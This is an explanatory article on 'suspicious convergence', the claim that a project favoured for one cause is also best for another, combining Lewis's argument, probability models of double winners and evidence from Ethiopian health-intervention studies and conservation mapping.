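# Suspicious convergence: claims that one project is among the best for several causes

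## What suspicious convergence is

Suspicious convergence is a pattern in arguments about where money or effort will do the most good. Someone favours a project because it serves one goal, later comes to care about a different goal, and concludes that the same project is also the best or nearly the best way to serve the new one. This conclusion can be correct. It counts as suspicious convergence when bias in favour of the project explains the claim better than the facts do.

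Gregory Lewis (2016) named the pattern in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* and illustrated it with an invented conversation. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about improving human welfare, and Oliver says he thinks donating to the opera is best for that too. He may be right, but what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, and Oliver is an opera enthusiast, so Eleanor has some reason to suspect that he looked for a second argument because he already liked the conclusion.

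Lewis, who worked in medicine, was writing for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* appears in the EA Forum's *Winners of the First Decade Review*, a list of the best-regarded writing from the movement's main discussion site. One online copy of the essay links to more than a hundred later posts and comments that cite it, the most recent from May 2026. Several of those posts are about nuclear risk.

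### Four strengths of claim

The primary cause is the goal for which people first chose a project (for Oliver, the arts), and the secondary cause is another goal that they later say the project serves (human welfare). A co-benefit is any benefit the project has for the secondary cause. The option set is all the projects that the same money or time could support.

Oliver claims that giving to the opera is best for human welfare, which is the strongest of four claims he could have made. The weakest is that it helps human welfare, which is almost certainly true, since audiences enjoy themselves and singers get paid. The second is that it helps substantially, which would require an estimate of how much, but only for opera. The third is that it is near-best, meaning that it falls in the top 10 percent of the option set.

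Showing that a project is near-best takes much more evidence than showing that it helps substantially. Facts about the opera are enough to show that it helps, even a great deal. To show that it is near-best, Oliver also needs facts about vaccines, clean water, cash grants to poor families and everything else that Eleanor's money could buy. If the option set holds 1,000 projects, a near-best project has to beat at least 900 of them and the best project has to beat 999. An opera lover may know a lot about opera but nothing about the other 999 projects. Suspicion is therefore warranted mainly for claims that a project is near-best or best for the secondary cause.

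Lewis draws a similar distinction. He finds convergence much less surprising when the claim is weaker. For example, it is less surprising that a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better for the environment than that it is best in every respect, including taste. He also thinks it "pretty likely" that the top project for one cause will be pretty good for another. He mainly criticizes claims that a project is "best", though one of his examples concerns enthusiasts who call their project a "leading" choice, which is closer to a near-best claim. It is harder to say how much suspicion a near-best claim deserves. If two goals are at all positively correlated, projects that are strong on one will be more common among projects that are strong on the other than among projects in general.

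### No, weak and strong convergence

A chart with one dot for every project in the option set helps explain why a double winner should be rare. Dots further to the right represent projects that do more for the arts, and dots higher up represent projects that do more for human welfare. Lewis distinguishes three shapes the dots might make.

With no convergence, the dots form a shapeless cloud. The opera is the dot furthest to the right, but its position there doesn't help predict its height, so in a set of 100 projects it has a 1 in 100 chance of also being the highest. With strong convergence, all the dots lie along a rising line, so the one furthest to the right must also be the highest, and Oliver's claim would follow. Weak convergence is a positive but imperfect correlation between how well options serve the two goals. The dots then fill an ellipse that tilts upward to the right. Eleanor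 should raise her guess about the opera's height because it is far to the right, but the highest dot is usually a different one.

Lewis thinks that most pairs of goals look like the tilted ellipse, including the pairs that matter to effective altruists. For example, he thinks that what is good for reducing global poverty is broadly good for the far future too. He gives two reasons why the top dot for one goal is usually not the top dot for the other. The first is chance. A project's effect on welfare depends partly on things other than what makes it good for the arts. Only one project is at the far right, but many are a little to its left, and any of those may happen to do very well on these other things. Similarly, the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, even though a fast serve helps. The second reason is that projects near the top often got there by specialising. Across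 the whole population, people who run well also tend to throw well, but elite athletes train for one or the other, so among them the two abilities can even be negatively correlated.

Double winners are rarer in some cases than in others. They are more likely when there are few options. If Eleanor's only alternative to the opera were punching people in the face, the opera would win on nearly any measure. They are also more likely when the two goals are very similar, as with the 100 metres and the 200 metres, or when a few projects do enormously more good than the rest, which stretches the ellipse towards a point. Lewis concedes that the projects effective altruists compare often do differ this much. He still expects it to be uncommon for one project to come top for two such goals, but that expectation needs numbers to support it.

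### The argument in steps

The case for suspicion combines this point about rankings with a point about people. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

1. An option that is best for one goal is rarely best for another.
2. People attached to a project tend to find further reasons for it.
3. So when an attached person claims that the project is also best for a second goal, bias is a more likely source of the claim than discovery.
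4. So the claim deserves less credit than its arguments would otherwise earn, until it has independent support.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had made the point about people decades earlier, when he noticed that supporters of a nuclear test ban held a set of separate beliefs that all happened to favour a ban. Linchuan Zhang gives a more recent account in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021). Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that supports a conclusion one already wants. Zhang's best illustration is a confession by a consultant who had once estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the published paper about ten years later, the consultant found small slants towards the device at almost every choice. Each estimate was reasonable on its own, so peer reviewers had caught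 nothing, and the consultant had felt objective throughout. This is one person's story, which Zhang took from a comment on a blog, so it can't establish how common the problem is. It does show that people can be biased in this way without being dishonest, and that checking the assumptions one at a time may not reveal the bias.

Zhang adds a mechanism that works even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose a hundred people each make an honest but rough estimate of how much good a project does. Those with high estimates will go to work on it, and they are the ones who will later write about its merits. A reader who hears only from them will get an inflated picture even though nobody slanted anything, so for Eleanor's purposes the effect is much the same as bias.

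We can infer bias by considering whether Oliver's claim came from a true discovery or from his attachment to opera. Such a discovery is possible only for the rare project that really is best for both goals, while attachment can lead people to make the claim about almost any project that has admirers. This reasoning depends on Oliver's attachment, so the same claim would call for a different response if it came from someone who had no interest in opera and had set out to find the best way of improving human welfare.

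Nor is bias the only thing that might lead attached people to make such claims. Insiders may simply know more. Lewis suggests one way to tell the difference, which is to compare people who came to the opera first and to questions of human welfare afterwards with people who met the two in the reverse order. If the opera-first group makes Oliver's claim far more often, then bias is at work in one group or the other. In a comment on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, the head of Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes donations to effective charities, offered another explanation. People who work on a cause often get asked to argue for it. She was herself deeply uncertain which cause was best, yet because of her job others expected her to make the case for ending extreme poverty, and a listener could easily mistake that assigned role for rationalisation. (She also thought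 that people who keep playing the role may end up believing it.)

The last step is to give less credit, but still some, because Oliver could be biased and right. Lewis acknowledges that rejecting a claim purely because of its source is a recognised fallacy, but he answers that a listener who cannot check everything must still consider how the speaker selected the evidence. For example, someone unsure whether God exists would be unwise to rely only on a Christian apologist's presentation, however persuasive, because the apologist has probably chosen the considerations that favour belief.

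Independent support would be evidence from a search that started with the secondary cause. A coach picking a relay team does better to time the runners than to measure how far they can throw, even though the two abilities go together. Similarly, Lewis holds that if the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets, comes top in a search for what most improves human welfare, that is much stronger evidence that it is best for welfare than the opera would have from coming top in a search for what most helps the arts. He allows an exception for goals so hard to measure that a stand-in gives better guidance than a direct estimate.

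### Where Lewis saw the pattern

Lewis also drew examples from his own movement, effective altruism. People who had chosen their careers before they took up effective altruism often stayed in them, then gave reasons why staying was the best option, at least for them. Some supporters of animal welfare charities came to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and concluded that the charities they already supported were also the best ones for the far future. Supporters of global poverty charities concluded the same about theirs. Enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) decided that it was also a leading way to do good.

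In each case the person greatly changed their mind about what matters but kept the same plans. Lewis regards this as one sign of bias that people can look for in themselves. If Eleanor becomes convinced that the far future is what counts, her giving and perhaps her career should change. If only her reasons for doing what she did before change, something has probably gone wrong. He allows for exceptions, such as people who have considered the case for the far future and rejected it, or whose skills and obligations make changing careers difficult.

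He also noticed that people making these arguments tended to leave out a comparison. They would point to some benefit for the far future (animal charities make people care about other species, which might lead to a kinder civilisation), then remark that direct work on the far future is very speculative. But the benefit they had described was speculative too, and hardly anyone went on to compare the two. If animal charities matter chiefly for their effect on the far future, their supporters ought to rank them by that effect, and the rankings should change. Yet the charities that people recommended for the sake of the far future were usually the ones they already recommended for the sake of animals. This seems to be his most telling observation, because it shows the same unlikely agreement again, within a single cause. However, it rests on his impression of a community he knew well, and he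 gives no count of who recommended what.

Lewis wrote that he had himself made "exactly the same sorts of suspicious arguments" for work on global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was really based on the merits. He could not think of good examples among causes concerned with the far future, which he attributed either to his own bias or to those causes being less well known. One reader has since proposed an example, the claim that building enormous language models is both a good way to make AI more capable and the best thing for AI safety.

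### Nuclear risk and AI risk

The pattern could also arise with nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear risk is the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons, whether deliberately, by accident or because one side misreads the other. AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways that the people responsible did not intend and cannot stop. The two risks overlap. Armed forces may build AI into nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and order or prevent nuclear use. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2025) describes AI, along with cyber and space capabilities, as making escalation between nuclear powers harder to predict, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) counts the possible spread of nuclear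 weapons among the dangers that more capable AI makes worse. Some of the same institutions work on both risks. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation in 1945, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers lessons from the nuclear age for AI. So a person who has spent years on crisis hotlines, or on keeping launch decisions in human hands, can give sensible reasons why that work should also reduce AI risk. Those reasons may show that the work helps, but the overlap between the two risks does not establish that it is among the best ways to spend the same money on AI risk.

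## The chance that one option is best for two goals

Lewis expected double winners to be uncommon but put no figure on it. A simple model can supply one. Suppose Eleanor has n projects to choose from, each with a score X for the arts and a score Y for human welfare. Scores are measured in standard deviations from the average project, so a project with X = 2 is better for the arts than about 98 percent of projects. Both scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the correlation r measures how closely they are related. At r = 0 they are unrelated, and at r = 1 they put the projects in the same order. Values in between give weak convergence, the tilted ellipse. A correlation of 0.5 is a convenient working case, though real pairs of goals may be more or less closely related.

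In this model, the best guess for a project's welfare score is r times its arts score. At r = 0.5, a project four standard deviations above average for the arts is expected to be two above average for welfare. About one project in 30,000 scores above four, and about one in 44 scores above two, so the project would rank much lower for welfare. Lewis used the same example in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). He described it as an R-squared of 0.5, but his arithmetic fits a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-squared of 0.25 and means that one variable accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

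### Why the top project usually changes

Lewis's earlier essay begins with everyday examples. The baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest aren't quite the ones that cross the plate fastest, even though the two speeds are nearly the same thing. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, charts arm strength against grip strength. The person with the strongest arm is near the top for grip, but a couple of people have clearly stronger grips.

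To illustrate the role of chance, Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two traits are independent. Ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence are probably ordinary in conscientiousness, so their combined scores will be around four. Lewis estimates that for every ten such people, around 500 are three standard deviations above average in intelligence. Most of them are ordinary in conscientiousness too, but about 11 should be at least two standard deviations above average, which gives them combined scores of at least five. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though extreme intelligence has no downside in this example.

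### The chance of a double winner

To be best for both goals, a project has to beat each of the other n − 1 projects on both scores. Take one project with scores x and y, and write F(x, y) for the chance that a randomly chosen rival falls below it on both. The chance that all n − 1 rivals do so is F(x, y) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. We then average this over all the scores the project might have, using the joint density f(x, y), which tells us how common each pair of scores is. Finally we multiply by n, because any of the n projects could be the double winner:

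$$P_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(x,y)\,F(x,y)^{\,n-1}\,dx\,dy$$

*Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev, 2015) uses the same formula to find how likely several weather stations are to have their wettest day on the same day, as they would if one great storm covered the whole region.

When the two goals are unrelated, the formula reduces to 1/n. With only two projects, the formula reduces to 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two thirds at r = 0.5. There is no such simple expression for larger sets, so we have to simulate or integrate numerically. Gwern (2016), in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, simulated a correlation of 0.25 a million times for each size of set and found that the chance of a double winner fell from 58 percent with two projects to 18 percent with ten and 11 percent with twenty. For a correlation of 0.5, numerical integration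 gives these values:

| Projects in the option set | Chance of a double winner, unrelated goals | Chance of a double winner, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

The chance keeps falling as the set grows, and it tends toward zero for any correlation below 1. Gwern credits this result to a 1960 paper by Sibuya, who proved that the two maxima become independent as the number of draws increases. Gwern also writes that the chance "approaches" 1/n, which is misleading if it suggests that correlation stops mattering in large sets. At r = 0.5, a double winner is about 3 times as likely as it would be for unrelated goals when there are 10 projects, 11 times as likely when there are 100, and more than 40 times as likely when there are 1,000. The chance still falls because this multiple grows more slowly than the number of projects.

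The more projects there are, the stronger the correlation between two goals must be for one project to have an even chance of being best for both. Gwern estimated the required correlation as 0.43 with three projects, 0.78 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. With 193 projects, the largest set in the simulation, it was 0.92, which is stronger than most people have in mind when they say that two goals "largely overlap".

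Gwern warns against concluding that the arts have little to do with welfare just because the best project for one isn't the best for the other. Even with a correlation of 0.9999 between the two, the best project for each will usually differ if the set of projects is large enough.

The size of the set also depends on how people draw it up. Oliver can raise the opera's chances of coming first by comparing it with nine other arts projects instead of everything Eleanor's money could buy. A list can also overstate the number of options. If a list of 100 projects is really ten projects in ten slightly different versions each, versions of the same project will have similar scores, and the chance that one project (in some version) wins on both goals will be closer to the figure for ten than to the figure for 100. So before we use the table, we need to know how many distinct options there are.

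### Best and near-best

With 100 projects and a correlation of 0.5, the answers for "best" and "near-best" are very different. The highest of 100 standard normal scores is 2.51 on average. If the opera is the best project for the arts, its expected arts score is 2.51 and its expected welfare score is half that, 1.25, compared with 2.51 for the best welfare project.

A welfare score of 1.25 is good. It beats about 89 percent of projects, so it falls just outside the top tenth, which begins at 1.28. The opera's actual score could be well above or below 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.89. From these numbers we can work out how likely each of several claims is to be true:

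- The opera is better than average for welfare: 92 percent.
- It is in the top quarter: 74 percent.
- It is near-best, meaning in the top tenth: 49 percent.
- It is the best of all: 11 percent.

(A score high enough for the top hundredth of all possible projects has a probability of 11 or 12 percent, so it makes little difference here whether "best" means beating the other 99 projects or passing that fixed mark.)

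Lewis was therefore right on both counts, at least for this correlation. If Oliver says the opera is best for welfare and we know only that it is best for the arts, he has about an 8 in 9 chance of being wrong. But a claim that it is near-best for welfare has about an even chance of being true, so that claim isn't very surprising, and it is a mistake to treat the two as equally suspicious.

The answer for near-best claims is very sensitive to the correlation. With 100 projects:

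| Correlation | Expected welfare score of the opera | Chance it is best for welfare | Chance it is near-best for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 27% | 79% |
| 0.91 | 2.28 | 50% | 96% |

A sceptic who thinks the correlation is 0.25 and an enthusiast who thinks it is 0.75 will both doubt that the opera is best. But the sceptic will put the chance that it is near-best at one in four, and the enthusiast will put it at four in five. Since they disagree about the correlation, they should look for data on it before arguing about anyone's motives.

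As the number of projects grows, the opera's chance of being near-best for welfare rises, while its chance of being best falls towards zero. The more projects there are, the more extreme the opera's winning arts score will be, which raises its expected welfare score. The welfare score needed to reach the top tenth stays the same. At r = 0.5, the opera's chance of being near-best is 29 percent with ten projects (where the top tenth is just the top project), 49 percent with 100 and 65 percent with 1,000. With a million projects it would be about 90 percent.

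Engineers have studied the near-best chance in detail. They often have too many designs to test properly, so they rank them with a cheap test and hope that the winner will also do well in the real one. Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2019), in *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model*, give the example of vaccine candidates that researchers rank by computer experiment before clinical trials. Engineers call it "goal softening" when they settle for a design in the top few percent rather than the best. Chin and colleagues show that a normal model with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to observing the true score with added noise of three times its variance. Even with that much noise, the top-ranked candidate out of 100 has about an even chance of being in the true top tenth. *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning* (2021) states the general result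 that, for any positive correlation, the chance of a near-best pick approaches certainty as the number of candidates grows.

The chance of finding a project that is near-best for both goals rises further if we can choose among several leading projects. Of the ten best projects for the arts, about three should also be in the top tenth for welfare, compared with one if the goals were unrelated. The chance that at least one of the ten is in the top tenth for welfare is about 98 percent. So in this model, some leading arts project is almost certainly near-best for welfare, but it is much less certain that the one a person already supports is. Oliver may have evidence for the first claim that does not support the second.

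All these figures assume that the opera is the best project for the arts, but usually people know only that it looks best on estimates that contain errors. Lewis points out that the same reasoning applies to estimated and actual effects, which is why projects at the top of a list of estimates tend to disappoint. Suppose that estimates of how much projects do for the arts have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, and that the errors are unrelated to welfare. Then the correlation between estimated arts scores and true welfare scores is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The project that looks best for the arts has an expected welfare score of 0.88, and its chance of being near-best for welfare drops from about a half to about a third.

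### What heavy tails change

Lewis credits the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt with the idea that one option is more likely to be best for both goals when the distributions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve. For example, a few charities might do a hundred times as much good as the typical one. The claim is true for some kinds of heavy tail and false for others.

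A common way to get a heavy-tailed distribution is to take normal scores and turn each score z into a benefit of e^z. The benefits are then lognormal, so none are negative, most are modest, and a few are very large. Because a higher score always gives a higher benefit, every project keeps its place in both rankings, and the chance of a double winner stays at exactly 11 percent. Dombry and colleagues state the general result that this chance depends only on how the two sets of ranks are related, so no transformation that preserves order can affect it. A chart of the benefits looks more pointed only because the transformation has stretched the axes.

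The lognormal version does change how much good is lost by picking the wrong project. In the simplest case, one standard deviation multiplies the benefit by e, or about 2.7. The opera's expected welfare score is 1.25 standard deviations below that of the best welfare project, so it typically does about 3.5 (e^1.25) times less good for welfare. Its share of best, the fraction of the best project's benefit that it delivers for the same money, is a little under 30 percent. (Comparing average benefits instead of typical ones gives a ratio of about 2.6, because averages also count the occasions when the opera does unusually well.) If projects differ more, so that one standard deviation multiplies the benefit by 7.4, the typical gap grows to about 12 times and the opera's share of best falls to 8 percent.

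The opera is also 1.25 standard deviations above the average welfare score, so in the simpler case it typically does 3.5 times as much for welfare as the middle-ranking project. Oliver could truthfully tell Eleanor this, and it would sound like a good reason to donate, but her money would still do about 70 percent less for welfare than it could.

The measured value of r depends on whether we calculate it from the lognormal benefits or from their logarithms. If the logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the benefits themselves will have a correlation of about 0.38 for the same 100 projects. A correlation between ranks avoids this problem.

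Heavy tails make double winners more likely when the extreme values come from something that the two goals share. Suppose a project's value is X = S + U for the arts and Y = S + V for welfare. S helps both goals equally and might be the number of people the project reaches, while U helps only the arts and V only welfare. Suppose also that all three are independent and have equally heavy power-law tails, so that values ten or a hundred times the typical one keep appearing. When the sum of two such parts is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. The arts winner will therefore be the project with the largest S or the largest U, and the welfare winner will be the project with the largest S or the largest V. One project wins both if the largest S is bigger than the largest U and the largest V. Each of the three is equally likely to be the biggest, so in a very large set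 the chance is one third. A formula that Dombry and colleagues prove for the extremes of such models gives the same answer.

If S, U and V are normal with equal variances, X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of a double winner falls to zero as the set grows. If the three parts instead have power-law tails (and finite variances), the correlation is still 0.5, but the chance approaches one third.

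The result changes if the parts are unequal. If S produces the top score on each goal 80 percent of the time, the chance that one project is best for both goals in a very large set is two thirds. If only S has a power-law tail and U and V are normal, the chance approaches 100 percent as the set grows, because the project with the largest S scores highest on both goals. If U and V have power-law tails and S is normal, the chance approaches zero, even if S produces a substantial correlation between the two scores across ordinary projects.

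Lewis is therefore right about one kind of heavy tail. Enormous differences in how much good projects do don't help Oliver by themselves. He needs whatever makes the opera extraordinary for the arts to also make it extraordinary for welfare. If the opera is the best arts project because it has the finest singers, its main advantage belongs in U, and Eleanor can expect little of that advantage to carry over to welfare.

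Even without heavy tails, the correlation alone doesn't determine the chance that one project is best for both goals. Gwern reports a formula from a contributor named Matt F., who replaced the normal model with the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula, a different way of linking two sets of ranks. Matt F. matched the overall agreement between the rankings to that of a normal model, but the copula gives less agreement at the top. For the equivalent of r = 0.5, the chance is 2/(n + 1) for n projects. This is two thirds for two projects, exactly as in the normal model, but 2 percent for 100 projects, compared with 11 percent in the normal model. The figure of one in nine therefore depends on the shape of the normal distribution as well as on the correlation, and we would need data on the top projects to know whether it is too high or too low.

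### Trade-offs at the extremes

In the wealth example, nobody had to give up conscientiousness to be clever, but real options often involve giving something up. Lewis suggests that extreme height may make a basketball player less agile, and that a tennis player who concentrates on serving may neglect the rest of the game. He guesses that such trade-offs are common, but doubts that they explain every case where the top performers differ.

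An ordinary trade-off needs no separate correction because the correlation already includes it. In Lewis's example of runners and throwers, suppose each athlete has general fitness A and specialisation D, so that running ability is A + D and throwing ability is A − D. If A and D are normally distributed and the variance of A is three times that of D, the correlation between running and throwing is 0.5. This is the same model as before, so the chance that the best of 100 runners is also the best thrower is again 11 percent.

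Trade-offs can substantially lower the chance of a double winner when they are concentrated among the top performers. Suppose D is small for most people but very large for the few who train for years at one event. The fastest runner will almost certainly be one of those few, and their training for running will have made them worse at throwing. The chance of a double winner may then be lower than 1/n, the figure for unrelated goals, because the best runner is an unusually poor thrower. This can happen even when the correlation across the whole population is positive.

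Something similar could happen with the opera. Among ordinary arts organisations, well-run ones may do better for both the arts and welfare. But an opera house that wants to be the best in the world for the arts will spend its next million on star singers and new commissions, when cheap tickets or music lessons in schools might have done more for welfare. If we then use the correlation among ordinary organisations to estimate the opera house's effect on welfare, our estimate will be too high. To check for this, we would have to look at what the leading projects gave up to become leaders.

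A negative correlation among top performers doesn't prove that two goals trade off against each other. In the first comment on *Why the tails come apart*, a reader pointed out that selection can produce such a correlation where no trade-off exists, and gave the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Maths and verbal scores rise together across all students, but they can be negatively correlated within a single university, because each university tends to admit people with similar totals. Among students with the same total, anyone who did better in maths must have done worse on the verbal part. This is called Berkson's paradox. A foundation that shortlists projects by overall merit will see the same pattern, and may wrongly conclude that doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. This kind of selection doesn't make it any less likely that one project is best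 for both goals, because such a project would also have the highest total and so appear on every shortlist ranked by totals.

### Projects that nothing beats on both goals

If no project wins on both goals, Eleanor may still want one that serves both well. She can begin by discarding every project that some other project beats on both scores. The remaining, undominated projects form what economists call the Pareto frontier. In choosing among them, she can do better on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

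If the two goals are unrelated, we can calculate the expected number of undominated projects. If we rank the 100 projects from best to worst for the arts, the first is undominated because nothing beats it for the arts. The second is undominated if it scores higher than the first for welfare, which has a chance of 1/2. The third has to beat both projects above it for welfare, which has a chance of 1/3, and so on. The expected number is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With 1,000 projects, it is about 7.5. So even if the goals are unrelated, Eleanor can reduce 100 projects to about five before she has to decide how much she cares about each goal. A positive correlation shortens the list further, and if only one project remains, it is the best for both goals.

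The best all-rounder is the project with the highest sum of the two scores. With 100 projects and a correlation of 0.5, its expected score is 2.17 for each goal, while each specialist can expect 2.51 on its own goal but only 1.25 on the other. In the lognormal version where one standard deviation multiplies the benefit by 2.7, the all-rounder typically has a share of best of about 70 percent for both goals, while the opera has a little under 30 percent for welfare. Gwern makes the related point that, in hiring and selection, searching for someone who is top on every trait will often miss the best candidate overall, who may not be top on any. If Eleanor wants one project for two goals, she should score all the projects on both, because starting with the winner for one goal and asking what else it is good for will usually lead her to a worse choice.

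Oliver might fall back on the more modest claim that no other project is better than the opera for both the arts and human welfare. As long as the opera is the best project for the arts, this would be true even if the opera were the worst of all 100 projects for human welfare.

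## How often real interventions do well on two goals

In the normal model, the opera's chance of being near-best for welfare depends heavily on the correlation between the two goals. We can't learn from the model which correlation is realistic, so we need cases where someone has scored the same options on two goals. Ideally, we would have a count, across hundreds of such cases, of how often one option came first on both, but no such count seems to exist.

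Health economics comes closest to answering this question, because it has a standard way of scoring programmes on two goals at once. Extended cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much health a programme buys and how well it protects households from ruinous medical bills. In *Extended cost-effectiveness analysis in global health systems*, Najafi, Nekoei Moghadam and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for such studies, and 19 of the 1,955 records they found met their criteria. They aimed to map methods and judged the studies too varied to pool, so they didn't ask how often one option ranked first on both goals. The remaining evidence is in individual datasets, which researchers mostly built for other purposes.

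### Lives saved and poverty avoided

The clearest example is a study of Ethiopia by Verguet, Olson and colleagues (2015), *Health gains and financial risk protection afforded by public financing*. They modelled what would happen if the government paid the full cost of nine health interventions and each reached about 10 percentage points more of the people who need it. They estimated how many deaths each intervention would prevent and how many people would stay above the national poverty line because they no longer had to pay for treatment.

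The table gives both results per $100,000 of government spending. Where the paper states only totals, the rates come from dividing them by cost.

| Intervention | Deaths averted | Share of best | Poverty cases averted | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | 367 | 100% | 6 | 6% |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 170 | 46% | 14 | 14% |
| Caesarean section | 141 | 38% | 98 | 100% |
| Rotavirus vaccine | 64 | 17% | 34 | 34% |
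| Malaria treatment | 61 | 17% | 69 | 70% |
| Tuberculosis treatment | 38 | 10% | 96 | 98% |
| Pneumonia treatment | 13 | 4% | 74 | 76% |
| Hypertension treatment | 11 | 3% | 84 | 86% |
| Diarrhoea treatment | 7 | 2% | 80 | 82% |

(The paper's own totals imply somewhat lower death rates for two of the vaccines, 342 for measles and 142 for pneumococcal disease. The second figure would put the pneumococcal vaccine almost level with caesareans.)

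The top three for saving lives are the measles vaccine, the pneumococcal vaccine and caesarean section. The top three for preventing poverty are caesarean section, tuberculosis treatment and hypertension treatment. Only caesarean section is on both lists, and two lists of three drawn at random from the nine interventions would also share one on average.

Across the whole set, interventions that rank higher on one goal tend to rank lower on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Verguet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rates and found that every ten extra deaths averted went with about two fewer cases of poverty averted. The line explains 61 percent of the variation, but only 29 percent without the measles vaccine, so one extreme option accounts for much of the fit. Leaving out caesareans instead strengthens the negative rank correlation to −0.83, which means the order of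 the other eight interventions on one goal is close to the reverse of their order on the other.

The measles vaccine saves many lives per dollar because it costs about $1 per child, works 85 percent of the time and prevents a disease that kills 3.5 percent of those who catch it. But families pay only about $5 for a hospital stay for measles and 50 cents for an outpatient visit, so preventing it rarely keeps anyone out of poverty. Tuberculosis and hypertension can cost a household $65 to $90. Caesareans do well on both goals because the bill is large ($30 to $70) and because, in the model, 30 percent of women who need the operation and don't get it die.

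Of the nine interventions, the best for saving lives is the worst for preventing poverty. The best for preventing poverty ranks third for saving lives, and saves 38 percent as many lives as the measles vaccine for the same money. If near-best means the top tenth, only the top-ranked of nine interventions qualifies on each goal, so none is near-best on both. Three interventions (the two leading vaccines and caesareans) are undominated, meaning that no other intervention beats them on both goals. Caesareans beat each of the other six on both. If the two goals were unrelated, we would expect an average of 2.8 undominated interventions out of nine.

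These results also depend on how far coverage expands. When a government starts paying for a treatment, some of its money replaces fees that patients were already paying, which prevents poverty but doesn't treat anyone new. The rest pays for new patients, which saves lives. Verguet and colleagues reran the model with coverage rising by 5 and by 20 percentage points. Based on their totals, caesareans would avert about 85 deaths per $100,000 with the smaller increase and 211 with the larger, or about 25 percent and 61 percent as many as the best intervention for saving lives. Analysts who agree on the medical facts but assume different increases in coverage could therefore disagree about how well caesareans, the best option for preventing poverty, do on health.

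Verguet and colleagues call their analysis illustrative. They picked the nine interventions from a longer list of government priorities because these had better data and covered a range of ages, diseases and costs. If programmes get onto a priority list by being strong on at least one goal, Berkson's paradox could account for some of the negative correlation.

The set also leaves out programmes whose main purpose is to reduce poverty. Caesareans are the best of nine health interventions for preventing poverty, but a finance minister who cared mainly about poverty would also consider cash payments and other social protection. *Conceptualizing monetary benchmarks for health investments toward poverty reduction* sets out a way to make that comparison by estimating what it costs to prevent one case of poverty through each kind of spending. Adding poverty programmes to the set could lower a health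 programme's share of best for poverty but could not raise it.

A later study of Ethiopia, *Balancing health and financial protection in health benefit package design* (Lofgren, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), compared a larger set of 20 interventions on deaths averted and cases of catastrophic spending averted. It defined catastrophic spending as medical payments above 10 percent of a household's consumption per person. It found few clear priorities across both measures. A package of basic surgery costing $21 million would prevent 50,364 cases of catastrophic spending and 356 deaths, which is about 240 cases but fewer than two deaths per $100,000.

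Lofgren and colleagues then searched for the best package of interventions at each budget, and found that it changed with both the goal and the budget. When they maximised financial protection, raising the budget sometimes reduced the number of lives saved. The best package for a single goal could also change abruptly. Between $60 million and $65 million, basic surgery, which greatly benefits household finances, became affordable and replaced skilled birth attendance and blood-pressure screening for pregnant women.

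They also weighted the two goals against each other, which makes it easier to choose a single package. With $30 million, the package that saves the most lives is also the best overall if preventing one death is worth at least as much as preventing 0.7 cases of catastrophic spending, which nearly everyone would accept. With $10 million, preventing one death has to be worth at least 13 cases. Other packages still protect more households from catastrophic spending, so this one is best overall only because we care more about the lives it saves.

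One programme can come first on two goals when researchers compare only a few closely related programmes. *Health gains and financial risk protection afforded by public financing* (Assebe, Kwete and colleagues, 2020) compared four malaria interventions in Ethiopia, and drug treatment saved the most lives and averted the most household spending per dollar. *Health gains and financial risk protection* (Pecenka, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) compared treating diarrhoea with treating it and also vaccinating against rotavirus. For $1 million, treatment alone saved 44 lives and $115,000 of private spending, while the combination saved 61 lives and $150,000. In sets this small, one programme will often come first on both goals by chance alone. The goals in both studies are also closely linked, since preventing an illness prevents both the deaths and the medical bills it would cause. The diarrhoea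 result is less clear-cut if helping poorer families is a third goal, because the health benefits went mostly to poorer families and the financial benefits to better-off ones.

### Species, carbon and other benefits from land

Conservation planners can compare thousands of options, because they can give every patch of land one score for its species and another for its ecosystem services. These services are benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water and stored carbon. *Global mapping of ecosystem services and conservation priorities* (Naidoo, Balmford and colleagues, 2008) was one of the first such comparisons for the whole world. *Ecosystem Services Lack Congruence with Conservation Priorities*, a short summary of the study, gives the main result in its title. It adds that many services are local, so a coarse global map will miss them.

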